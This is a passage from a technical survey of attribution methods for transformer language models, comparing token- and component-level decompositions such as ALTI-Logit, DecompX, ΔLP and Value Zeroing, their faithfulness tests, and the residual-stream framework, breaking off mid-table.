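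The test assumes that the model uses the same evidence a linguist would, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked at GPT-2 XL's mistakes. When the model preferred the wrong continuation, the deciding words generally contributed less to the logit difference. This is some evidence that the model relies on those words. The logit difference is negative in these cases, so some contributions must be lower, but the lower contributions could have come entirely from other words or from the feed-forward networks.

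The IOI results agree with earlier intervention experiments on GPT-2 Small, in which Wang and colleagues identified attention heads that copy the correct name and others that suppress it. As expected, the logit contributions are positive for the first kind and negative for the second.

In a translation model, attention weights and norms are the same whichever word the decoder produces next, as Ding and colleagues' argument implies, but a logit contribution depends on that word through o_w. Ferrando and colleagues used logit contributions to align German and English words on the same test set as before. The alignment error rate was 26.0 percent, compared with 38.8 for ALTI's proximity score and 41.4 for norms. For the multilingual model M2M, it was 27.3 percent, compared with 36.4 for the proximity score and 96.4 for raw attention weights.

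### The final normalization and the softmax

GPT-2 normalizes the final vector before multiplying it by W_U. With the scale frozen, a piece c therefore contributes

    ( ((c − μ(c)) / σ) ⊙ γ ) · o_w

to the logit of w. As with the context-mixing ratio, the shared σ doesn't affect how the pieces compare. Centring and the gain can, but they don't depend on the input. An analyst can include them in advance by multiplying each o_w by γ and subtracting the mean of the result. The published logit formulas of Ferrando and colleagues and *DePass* leave out the final normalization. A frozen scale also means that a contribution doesn't predict what deleting the piece would do, as Baroni and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 Small showed.

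The softmax is a bigger obstacle because a word's probability depends on all the other logits too. Here is an invented case with a vocabulary of three words, in which "wedding" is one of the context words:

| | "groom" | "cake" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution of "wedding" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Probability without the contribution | 42% | 16% | 42% |

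"Wedding" contributes nothing to the logit of "the", but it raises the other two logits, those of "cake" and "groom", by the same amount. This lowers the probability of "the" from 42 to 9 percent, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers "groom" to "cake".

A contribution's effect on a word's probability also depends on the starting probability. If the other logits stay the same, adding 1 to a word's logit raises its probability from 1 to 2.7 percent, from 50 to 73 percent, or from 99 to 99.6 percent. Dividing a probability among the contributions would therefore require another rule, as dividing the output of an activation function does.

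Jantsch and colleagues stop at the logits because gradients through the softmax almost vanish when the model is nearly certain, and any error made at this step would spread through the rest of the analysis. They acknowledge that their method therefore misses components that help a word by lowering its competitors' logits. Their example of a missed suppressive mechanism is the heads that work against the correct name in IOI. This is an odd choice, because those heads lower the logit of the correct name itself, and Ferrando and colleagues' signed scores show this effect.

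### Removing one token's share of the logits

Oh and Schuler take the softmax into account by recomputing it. They carry a separate vector for each input token through the whole network, as DecompX does, but for models that predict the next token. They freeze the attention weights and all the normalization scales, including the last one, and replace each activation function with its tangent. If z is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary, the result is

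    z = z₁ + z₂ + … + zᵢ + b

where zₖ is what input token k contributes to every logit. The term b collects everything that Oh and Schuler could not attribute to a token, namely the trained biases and the intercepts of the tangents, after all later layers have transformed them. They call it "bias-like" because, unlike a real bias, it varies with the sentence.

Unlike ALTI-Logit's token scores, these terms include the feed-forward networks and add up to the logits exactly. Oh and Schuler describe the decomposition as exact for virtually all contemporary transformers. The sum is exact, but the tangent is only one of several rules that would make it so, and the gated feed-forward networks in most current models would need an additional rule.

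To measure how important token k is for the next word w, they subtract its logits and apply the softmax again:

    ΔLP = log₂ P(w) − log₂ P₋ₖ(w),   where P₋ₖ = softmax(z − zₖ)

In the invented example, ΔLP for "wedding" is about 0.7 bits when the next word is "groom" and −2.2 bits when it is "the". The measure requires only one run of the model, since nothing before the softmax changes. The attention weights and scales still reflect "wedding", so the measure doesn't show what the model would do with a text that lacks the word. An analyst can remove several tokens at once, or add up ΔLP over several predicted tokens to score a longer word.

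### Collocation, syntax and coreference in OPT

Oh and Schuler applied ΔLP to OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, to find which context words matter most to its predictions. They used 162,882 predicted words from CoNLL-2012, a corpus of news, conversations and other texts annotated for grammar and coreference. For each one, they took the context word with the highest ΔLP, then fitted a regression to these ΔLP values.

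Two of the predictors measure collocation, the tendency of two words to occur together. Both use pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. One counts adjacent words and the other counts words in the same document. The remaining two predictors say whether the context word and the predicted word are grammatically linked, and whether they belong to expressions for the same person or thing. The coefficients below are per standard deviation of the predictor, with all predictors included. The last column shows how much each predictor improves the fit (in log-likelihood) when added alone to a baseline of word position, distance and the model's confidence:

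| Predictor | Coefficient | Improvement alone |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, adjacent words | 1.22 | 6,151 |
| PMI, same document | 1.29 | 5,076 |
| Syntactic dependency | 1.06 | 3,860 |
| Coreference | 0.12 | 239 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that language models rely primarily on collocation, as when "medical" predicts "hospital". Collocation ranks first in the table, but syntactic dependency is not much lower, and coreference matters very little. The regression also covers only the context word with the highest ΔLP for each prediction, so it explains how large that ΔLP is, not why that word ranked highest. This could affect their finding that more distant context words have higher ΔLP, because a distant word may enter the data only if its contribution is unusually large.

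A second experiment is more direct because it compares all the earlier words in the sentence. For a word with n grammatical links to earlier words, Oh and Schuler checked how many of the n words with the highest ΔLP were the linked ones. On Wall Street Journal text, 56.2 percent were, compared with 29.2 percent for a random choice. The share was highest for adjectives and their nouns (82.6 percent) and for compounds (80.4), both of which have high PMI, and much lower for determiners (52.0). Direct objects reached 70.4 percent even though verbs and their objects have a rather low average PMI, which suggests that the model uses some syntax beyond collocation.

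For coreference, they checked whether the context word with the highest ΔLP belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. The answer depended strongly on the type of word:

| Predicted expression | ΔLP | Simple baseline | Repeats an earlier head word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular proper noun | 61.2% | 23.2% | 68.8% |
| Singular common noun | 43.4% | 12.6% | 48.8% |
| Personal pronoun | 26.6% | 36.8% | 30.9% |
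| All types | 38.2% | 28.7% | 43.3% |

The baseline picks the most recent word with the same part of speech. Oh and Schuler attribute the good result for proper nouns to repetition, since the model often predicts a name from an earlier occurrence of the same name. For pronouns, ΔLP does worse than the baseline.

This seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues' BLiMP results, where ALTI-Logit scored 0.96 at finding the word that a reflexive pronoun refers to. Part of the difference comes from the short sentences in BLiMP, where even a random ranking scores 0.70. The two methods also measure different things. ΔLP measures what makes "she" likely compared with the whole vocabulary, and much of that may come from words that signal a pronoun is coming. A contrastive score for "herself" over "himself" removes whatever favours both pronouns equally, and what remains depends mainly on the person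 they refer to. Contrastive scores on Oh and Schuler's data would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

### NormXLogit

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, propose a much cheaper score that involves no decomposition. In a classifier, the output head normally reads only one vector, such as the one for BERT's CLS token. NormXLogit applies the same head to every token's final vector and multiplies the logit of the predicted class by the length of the token's input embedding:

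    score of token k = ‖xₖ⁰‖ × logit of the predicted class, computed from xₖᴸ

Here L is the last layer. Abbasi and colleagues give two reasons for this formula. First, final vectors still largely represent their own tokens, so the tokens whose vectors resemble the CLS vector should be the ones that influenced it. Second, embeddings with larger norms tend to belong to rarer, more informative words.

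The scores don't add up to the prediction, and they aren't contributions in the sense used so far, because no information passes from a token's final vector to the CLS vector after the last layer. In a model such as Llama 2, where a position receives information only from earlier words, the classification head's output at position k shows roughly how the model would classify the text if it ended there.

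Abbasi and colleagues tested the method by masking or deleting the highest-scoring tokens and measuring the average drop in the predicted class's probability. SST-2 is the film-review task, MNLI tests logical inference and QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question:

| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | BERT, QNLI | Llama 2, SST-2 | Llama 2, MNLI | Llama 2, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
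| Random | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 |
| Logit without the norm | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.394 | 0.341 | 0.518 | 0.378 |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 |
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.460 | – | – | – |

On BERT, DecompX beats NormXLogit on every task. But NormXLogit works on models for which DecompX was not available, and it needs little memory. On one 48-gigabyte graphics card, it could process 750 long inputs at once, while DecompX could process one. The embedding norm makes almost no difference on Llama 2, so NormXLogit's success there comes from the logits.

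In another experiment, Abbasi and colleagues scored tokens in RoBERTa by how strongly their vectors predicted a given word, again to find the word that decides a grammatical choice. Scoring tokens by the logit of the word "plural" worked better than using the logit of the word the model had to choose. They suggest that this is because the sentences tested number agreement. The result also suggests that the score detects what information a token's vector contains, not how much the token contributed to the choice.

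### Logit contributions in recent models

*DePass* computes how much each token contributes to the logits in Llama and Qwen models. For "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of", where the model predicts "Germany", "capital" contributes 5.27 and "Berlin" 3.48. These numbers depend on another rule for the feed-forward network. The rule divides each hidden unit's output among the tokens by applying a softmax to their contributions to the unit's pre-activation, so even a token that contributes zero gets a positive share.

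The dot product works with any direction, not only a word's vector. To find the input tokens that push the model towards a false answer, *DePass* also computes dot products with the direction of a classifier trained to detect untruthful statements from hidden vectors. In one test, false information in the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 60.6 to 3.3 percent. Masking the tokens with the largest contributions raised it to 59.2 percent, while an earlier method that applied a classifier to each token's own vector raised it to 16.0 percent. The contributions worked better for all six models on this dataset, but the earlier method did better for two of the six on a second dataset.

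*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) adapted ALTI-Logit to Mamba, a language model that uses recurrence instead of attention. On a copying task, the average precision for finding the copied tokens in Mamba-2 was 0.86 with norms, 0.71 with ALTI and 0.70 with ALTI-Logit. Taking the output word into account gave no advantage, perhaps because the token that contributes most to the vector in this task is usually the one the model outputs.

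Like DecompX, *DePass* becomes expensive for long texts. Jantsch and colleagues avoid this by starting from the output. If the frozen network turns a token's embedding x into the contribution xM, then

    (xM) · o_w = x · (o_w Mᵀ)

Jantsch and colleagues send the word's vector backward through the network once and take its dot product with each embedding. On a set of long question-answering prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, this took 129 seconds, compared with 5,452 for *DePass*. Their method also gives credit to queries and keys, using an approximation of the attention softmax, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

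*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) records the norm of every attention and feed-forward output and the amount each output adds to the logit of the word the model wrote. It uses both measurements to judge whether the model's answer is correct.

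## Testing whether a decomposition is faithful

The terms of any additive decomposition should sum to the vector or logit that the model computed. Mickus and colleagues' four terms for BERT did so to within rounding error. But a correct sum doesn't show that the decomposition is faithful. If an analyst swaps the contribution vectors of "cat" and "sat", the sum stays the same even though both contributions are wrong. The different ways of splitting a GELU unit's output also all give the correct sum, even when they give the same word contributions of opposite sign.

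To test whether a decomposition is faithful, researchers have to intervene and check whether the model responds as the scores predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions within a stated tolerance. The second is validity, which for masking means that the model's training included masked text. Under this definition, a method can be faithful only with respect to particular interventions.

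### Deleting words

The most common tests delete words. Ferrando and colleagues evaluated ALTI with two such measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If p is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, then for a given percentage k

    comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without its top k% of tokens)
    sufficiency       = p(x) − p(the top k% of tokens alone)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are each averaged over several values of k, the percentage of top-ranked tokens deleted or kept, up to 50 percent. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive with a probability of 0.95. Deleting the top 20 percent of tokens lowers this to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.60, where higher is better. Keeping only those tokens gives 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05, where lower is better.

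The same explanation can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. If a review contains five enthusiastic words and a method finds only one, that word may be enough to preserve the prediction, so the method scores well on sufficiency. It scores badly on comprehensiveness because deleting that word leaves the other four in the review.

Both measures use only the order of the scores. Multiplying the top word's score by a hundred would change neither result, so these tests can't confirm a claim that a word added 2.3 to a logit.

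The main objection to deletion-based measures is that they create unnatural text. Deleting "food" and "good" from "the food was not good" leaves "the was not", and the model may become less certain simply because it has never seen such a sentence. Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding by Zaman and Belinkov (2022) that these measures favour explanation methods that also alter the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a similar concern about those explanation methods, since altering a text can make it incoherent.

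Modarressi and colleagues replace tokens with MASK when they test DecompX, because BERT saw masked text in pretraining. This helps, but BERT's pretraining masked only about 12 percent of tokens, so a sentence with half its words masked is still unusual input for the model. Llama 2 has no MASK token, so Abbasi and colleagues had to delete tokens instead.

Their results show why such a test needs a random baseline. On MNLI, deleting Llama 2's input tokens in order of gradient norm lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.419, no more than deleting them in random order did (0.421). A large drop therefore proves little by itself, though the 0.421 isn't purely the effect of unnatural text, because random deletion sometimes removes important words. On SST-2, all three gradient methods did worse than random order with Llama 2. The main comparisons for ALTI and DecompX don't include a random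 ranking.

### ALTI, GlobEnc and the choice of yardstick

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with rollout, GlobEnc and several gradient methods. These are their results for BERT, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
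| Gradient norm | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI ranks first and rollout last in every column. The ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. On SST-2 and verb agreement, integrated gradients do better than the gradient norm on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. On IMDB, GlobEnc is slightly better than the gradient norm on comprehensiveness but more than twice as bad on sufficiency.

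*GlobEnc* instead used the rank correlation with gradient × input scores, which was between 0.72 and 0.78 on its three tasks. A high correlation is good evidence of faithfulness only if the gradient scores are faithful. In Ferrando and colleagues' test on SST-2, gradient × input had a comprehensiveness of only 0.199, so a method that reproduced its scores exactly would still do worse than ALTI.

The yardstick also matters for the dispute over the second layer normalization, which seemed essential in GlobEnc's comparison with gradient scores but made almost no difference when Ferrando and colleagues added it to ALTI. Their deletion results for norms with and without it allow a more direct comparison:

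| Comprehensiveness for BERT | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms, first normalization only | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc (norms, both normalizations) | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |

The second normalization improves the norms on reviews and makes them slightly worse on verb agreement. It therefore matters more for norms than for ALTI, but far less than we would expect from the correlations. A ranking can disagree with gradient × input almost completely and still identify some of the words the classifier's prediction depends on.

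### DecompX and the classification head

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX against both methods on four tasks. They masked the highest-scoring tokens in a fine-tuned BERT and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability. (HateXplain is a hate speech dataset.) The last three rows leave out one part of DecompX at a time:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
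| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

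DecompX outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on every task. ALTI beats both gradient methods on SST-2 and HateXplain but loses to both on MNLI and QNLI, where the input is a pair of sentences. Ferrando and colleagues had not tested ALTI on MNLI or QNLI, so it came first in every comparison in their paper partly because of the tasks they chose.

The ranking of the methods changes again when the test masks the least important tokens, where a smaller drop is better. On MNLI, integrated gradients come second when the most important tokens are masked, but ALTI does better than integrated gradients when the least important tokens are masked, with a drop of 0.191 against 0.203.

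A decomposition can do well in the test without being exact. In the row without biases, the terms no longer add up to the logit, yet the result improves slightly on three tasks and falls by only 0.016 on the fourth. Modarressi and colleagues still keep the biases because they shift the zero point and so help to show which words count for or against a class. A test that uses only the order of the tokens can't show whether the zero point is right.

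The classification head, the small network that turns BERT's final CLS vector into class scores, makes the biggest difference on every task, though only narrowly on MNLI. Neither ALTI nor GlobEnc includes it. Without it, DecompX does worse than both on SST-2 and worse than ALTI on HateXplain. Much of DecompX's advantage on these two tasks therefore comes from targeting a specific class, and carrying whole vectors through the layers is not enough on its own.

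But removing the classification head also changes how tokens are scored. With the head, Modarressi and colleagues use each token's signed contribution to a class, but without it they use the norm of the token's final vector, which ignores direction. Scoring those vectors with ALTI's proximity measure would give a fairer comparison between carrying vectors through the layers and using rollout.

The gradient methods are also at a disadvantage because Modarressi and colleagues reduce each token's gradient scores to a norm, which discards the sign. Suppose a negative review praises the photography as "great". DecompX can rank "great" last for the negative class, while a norm may rank it near the top. Masking "great" would then raise the model's predicted probability that the review is negative, and the gradient method would score worse because the norm removed a sign that the method had computed.

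Modarressi and colleagues also trained new BERT models on only the highest-scoring tokens, keeping 20 percent for SST-2 and 40 percent for sentence pairs. On SST-2, accuracy was 92.2 percent with tokens chosen by DecompX, 88.3 percent with ALTI and 64.6 percent with integrated gradients. This shows that DecompX selects informative words. It is weaker evidence that the original classifier relied on those words, because the new model can learn to use words that the original ignored.

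DecompX did worse than two other methods when Abbasi and colleagues tested it on STS-B, where the task is to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. They applied DecompX without the output head and again scored tokens by the norms of their final vectors. When they masked the top-scoring tokens, BERT's ratings had an average correlation of 0.336 with the human ratings (lower is better). Masking the tokens whose input embeddings had the largest norms gave 0.321, and NormXLogit gave 0.281.

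Absolute scores aren't comparable across these papers. On SST-2 with BERT, ALTI scores 0.317 in its own paper, which deletes tokens, and 0.416 in the DecompX paper, which masks them. DecompX scores 0.703 on MNLI in its own paper and 0.585 in the NormXLogit paper, although both mask tokens and measure the same kind of drop. The GlobEnc, DecompX and NormXLogit papers share an author, Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, so they don't independently confirm one another.

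### Zeroing a value instead of reading off a term

Value Zeroing, the deletion-based score from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, measures the influence of token j on position i by setting j's value vector to zero in every head, rerunning the layer and comparing the new output with the original:

    score = 1 − cos( x′ᵢ without the value of j, x′ᵢ )

Value Zeroing requires the analyst to rerun each layer once per token, but it doesn't need a rule for splitting the feed-forward network, because the network processes the altered vector directly. The normalization scale changes too, so the method avoids the gap between a contribution computed with a frozen scale and the effect of removal. The attention weights stay fixed, whereas deleting a word from the input would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the weights. Value Zeroing thus falls between reading a term from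 the decomposition and deleting a word.

Suppose, ignoring normalization and the feed-forward network, that a position's own vector is (2, 0) and the words "great" and "amusing" each add (0, 1), which gives (2, 2). A decomposition scored by μ, the normalized dot product, gives the position itself 50 percent and each word 25 percent. Zeroing either word leaves (2, 1), at a cosine distance of 0.05 from the original output, while zeroing both leaves (2, 0), at a distance of 0.29. The separate effects add up to only about a third of the joint effect, whereas contributions add up by construction. The distances also have no sign, so they show that the output moved but not whether the word supported it.

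*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* checked whether each method found the cue word that determines a masked word's form. The study also blanked out one input token at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct form fell relative to a wrong one. These are the rank correlations between this drop and each method's scores, combined over layers with rollout:

| Method | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
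|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, with residual and first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing's scores correlate best with the effects of blanking out words, but the correlation is still weak, at 0.31. GlobEnc's scores are almost unrelated to these effects, although they correlated at 0.77 with gradient × input on SST-2. The test may favour Value Zeroing because both remove one token at a time.

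Another experiment tested single-layer scores by using a classifier to predict "singular" or "plural" from the masked word's vector after each layer. In the pretrained model, the classifier's success correlated at 0.65 with Value Zeroing's score for the cue word. The correlation was 0.52 for the norms of attention alone and close to zero for ALTI and GlobEnc without rollout. This comparison is a little odd because the vector also carries information from earlier layers, while the score covers only what one layer adds. Changes in the classifier's success from one layer to the next are better evidence. In the fine-tuned model, the classifier improved noticeably at layers 4 and 9, where Value Zeroing also showed heavier use of the cue word.

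Modarressi and colleagues got poor results when they combined Value Zeroing with rollout to explain RoBERTa classifiers on SST-2 and MNLI, though they acknowledge that different settings may have contributed. Abbasi and colleagues also found it unfaithful on SST-2 with BERT. Modarressi and colleagues also criticise the blank-out test. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective may leave the prediction unchanged, so both look unimportant.

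This objection is fair for reviews, and it applies to Value Zeroing itself as well as to the test. It is weaker for the agreement sentences, because the benchmark is designed so that a single word determines the answer. Value Zeroing seems well suited to finding one decisive word within a layer, but less suited to reviews in which several words convey the same thing.

### Different training runs

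A method may fit one model but give different results for another copy trained the same way. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ten BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights. They fine-tuned all ten on SST-2 and compared the explanations for every pair of models. They measured the rank correlation over all tokens and the overlap between the top quarters of tokens, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number that appear in either set. For example, in a 20-token sentence, two top-five lists with four tokens in common overlap by 4/6, or 0.67. ALTI's explanations were more alike than those of the gradient methods on both measures.

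The test assumes that models with the same behaviour should get the same explanation. But a method can be stable across models without being faithful. For example, one that ranks words by their number of letters would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. Two models can also reach the same prediction in different ways, and a decomposition of their internal vectors ought to reveal the difference.

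Mickus and Vázquez asked a broader question: whether the terms of a decomposition tell us anything about how well a model works. Of their six translation models into English, three used the same Russian–English data with different random seeds, and the others translated from Slavic, Indo-European or many languages. For each term of their two splits, one by component and one by origin in the source or target text, they recorded its length relative to the whole vector and the cosine of the angle between the two. (Multiplying these two numbers gives μ.)

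Across training checkpoints, changes in these indicators often correlated well with changes in translation quality over the whole test set of 19,425 sentence pairs. The correlation varied a lot between runs. The correlation between BLEU, a standard quality score, and the cosine of the component-wise bias term was 0.10 in one Russian–English run and 0.41 in another. Some of the correlation may only reflect training time, since quality and geometry both change during training.

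For individual sentences, the correlations were often much lower. Mickus and Vázquez tested 3,000 sentences with another quality score, COMET, and noted that many of the correlations may be spurious. The correlations were most robust for the relative lengths in the split by origin. The indicators were also almost the same whether the decoder read a reference translation or searched for its own. If the geometry reflected how the model processed each sentence, it should have differed more between the two cases.

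They then compared how each indicator developed over training. Two of the three Russian–English runs often developed very differently, although one would expect all three to resemble each other more than they resemble models trained on other languages. With the split by origin, the Russian–English runs were not significantly more alike in any of the six comparisons (permutation tests, p = 0.22 to 0.50), but they were in some of the component-wise comparisons. Only three of the fifteen pairs of models are Russian–English pairs, so the test could easily miss a real similarity.

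Mickus and Vázquez conclude that the geometry is often highly specific to a model and that findings about one model need not hold for others. Lengths and cosines don't change when a whole vector space is rotated, so rotation alone can't explain the differences between runs. These differences limit what researchers can infer from a single copy of BERT or GPT-2, but they don't show that a decomposition misdescribes the model it was computed for, since accurate descriptions of different models should differ.

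### Comparisons on current models

Most of these tests come from researchers introducing a method, and their own method usually wins. The same is true of much recent work. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* compares its backward propagation method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rollout, integrated gradients, *DePass* and Information Flow Routes, a context-mixing method by Ferrando and Voita (2024). The new method was the most faithful on every dataset. All the others did much worse on IMDB, where the evidence for a review's sentiment is spread over many tokens.

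*Noiser* (2025) compared ten methods on six models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. On the LongRA dataset, rollout of attention weights had an average faithfulness score of 0.48, integrated gradients 2.25, and deleting one token at a time 3.01. The paper's own method scored 5.07. These averages may be unreliable, because for eight of the ten methods the published scores for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Rollout's low score is still plausible, since it also came last in Ferrando and colleagues' tests on BERT.

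Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the closest alternative to the decompositions. It starts from a logit and divides it backward through the network until every input token has a share. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier research had not compared LRP with ALTI-Logit, and introduces a benchmark for doing so. The two lines of work had developed in parallel for years, and researchers had mostly compared each with gradient-based methods.

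*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) is more independent because it uses attribution to diagnose failures rather than proposing a new method. It tested two transformer versions of LRP, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, on 60 failures of large language models. The two versions performed about equally well, and plain gradients appeared less faithful. In one example, both versions gave more weight than gradients did to the words that stated the violated instruction, such as "not allowed" and "commas". The comparison did not include ALTI or DecompX, so it can't show how either would perform on current models.

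### Checks for an analyst

- Run the same test on a random ranking of the tokens. If the method barely beats it, the drop in probability comes mostly from damaging the text.
- Remove words in more than one way, for example by deletion and by substituting another plausible word, and rely only on rankings that hold up under both.
- Remove groups of words as well as single words, because two words with the same meaning can each look unimportant alone.
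- Before reporting that a word added a certain amount to a logit, compare predicted and measured changes in that logit. A test of rankings can't support the number.
- Give every method the same information. If one explains a particular class with signed scores, the others should too.
- Repeat the analysis with another rule for the activation function and the biases, to see whether the conclusion depends on that choice.
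- Before making a claim about a task or a type of model, repeat the analysis on a copy trained from a different random seed.

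## Comparing these methods with the residual-stream view

The methods above explain one output at a time by measuring which tokens or components contributed to it. The residual-stream view uses the same sums to work out what procedure a network has learned and which of its weights carry it out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic gave this view its standard form in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They wanted to reverse-engineer transformers, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. They began with next-token predictors that had at most two layers, no feed-forward networks and usually 12 heads per layer, and their equations leave out biases and layer normalization.

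### A running sum that components read from and write to

Elhage and colleagues call the running sum at each position of a pre-LN transformer the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix, such as W_V, and "writes" to it by multiplying its own result by an output matrix, such as W_O, and adding the product to the stream. They describe the stream as a communication channel between components because it does no processing of its own.

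Since reading and writing are both linear, an analyst can multiply the output matrix of an early component by the input matrix of a later one. The product, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, shows how the later component responds to what the earlier one adds, even if many layers separate them. A 64-dimensional head can use only a small part of a 768-dimensional stream, so two heads may use separate parts and never affect each other. Anything a component writes stays in the stream until another component cancels it. Some heads appear to do this, since they mostly attend to the current token and their matrices reverse part of what they read.

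Each term in an additive decomposition is what one component or token added to the sum, so these decompositions describe what is written to the residual stream. Virtual weights describe how later components read from the stream, which most of the methods from 2020 to 2023 did not examine.

An earlier technique also relied on the running sum. In August 2020, a writer on the forum LessWrong who uses the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to its intermediate vectors, as if the model ended after layer l. Without normalization, the formula is

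    logitsˡ = xᵢˡ W_U

The logit lens shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer, but it decodes the residual stream as a whole. Elhage and colleagues argue that the stream is only the total of what many heads and hidden units have added, so it isn't the fundamental object to study. They prefer to multiply out the weights and connect each part of that total to the logits separately.

### The equations they have in common

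The function f in Kobayashi and colleagues' method multiplies x by W_V W_O and adds a bias. Elhage and colleagues treat W_V W_O as a single matrix, the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what a head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a token. Both groups also write a layer's attention output as a sum over heads, as do Ferrando and colleagues in ALTI.

These methods and the residual-stream view freeze the same quantities. Elhage and colleagues explain frozen attention as a thought experiment with two runs of the model. The first run records the attention weights, and the second uses them whatever the input, which makes the logits of an attention-only model a linear function of the tokens. For layer normalization, they merge the centring and the gain into neighbouring matrices and treat the scale as a variable multiplier. They note that this makes terms passing through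 different layers hard to compare, because their multipliers differ.

Elhage and colleagues also use a form of norm-based analysis. In their diagrams of a two-layer model, they multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector, and they credit Kobayashi and colleagues with also having recently introduced this approach. The two measures differ slightly, because Elhage and colleagues take the length before the output matrix is applied and Kobayashi and colleagues take it afterwards. Suppose two tokens have equal attention weights and the value vectors (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the output matrix halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The lengths are 3 and 2 before the output matrix but 1.5 and 4 after it, so the ranking reverses. The length after the output matrix is the better measure of what a head writes to the residual stream.

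The reason for the correction is also the same. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head often attends to a default token when nothing in the text matches the pattern it responds to, and that this token's value vector is small. Kobayashi and colleagues had found this behaviour for BERT's separator token.

### The paths through a two-layer model

The main mathematical step in the framework is to expand the whole model into paths. Take a model with two attention layers and no biases, normalization or feed-forward networks. Let Mₕ stand for W_V W_O in head h of layer 1, and M_g for the same product in head g of layer 2. The two layers compute

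    xᵢ¹ = xᵢ⁰ + Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʰ xⱼ⁰ Mₕ
    xᵢ² = xᵢ¹ + Σ_g Σₖ αᵢₖᵍ xₖ¹ M_g

Inserting the first line into the second and multiplying by W_U gives four kinds of term:

    logitsᵢ = xᵢ⁰ W_U                                  (direct path)
            + Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʰ xⱼ⁰ Mₕ W_U                    (a layer 1 head)
            + Σ_g Σⱼ αᵢⱼᵍ xⱼ⁰ M_g W_U                  (a layer 2 head)
            + Σ_g Σₕ Σₖ Σⱼ αᵢₖᵍ αₖⱼʰ xⱼ⁰ Mₕ M_g W_U    (one head, then another)

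With 12 heads in each layer, this makes 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues call a pair of heads in the last line a virtual attention head, because the pair has its own attention pattern (the product of the two patterns) and its own matrix, Mₕ M_g.

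For a numerical example, shrink every vector to a single number. The embeddings are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sat". Each layer has one head, which multiplies by 2 in layer 1 and by −0.5 in layer 2, and W_U multiplies by 1. The position of "sat" attends equally to both words in both layers, and "cat", which comes first, can attend only to itself. These are the contributions to the logit at "sat":

| Path | From "cat" | From "sat" | Total |
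|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 head | 2 | 1 | 3 |
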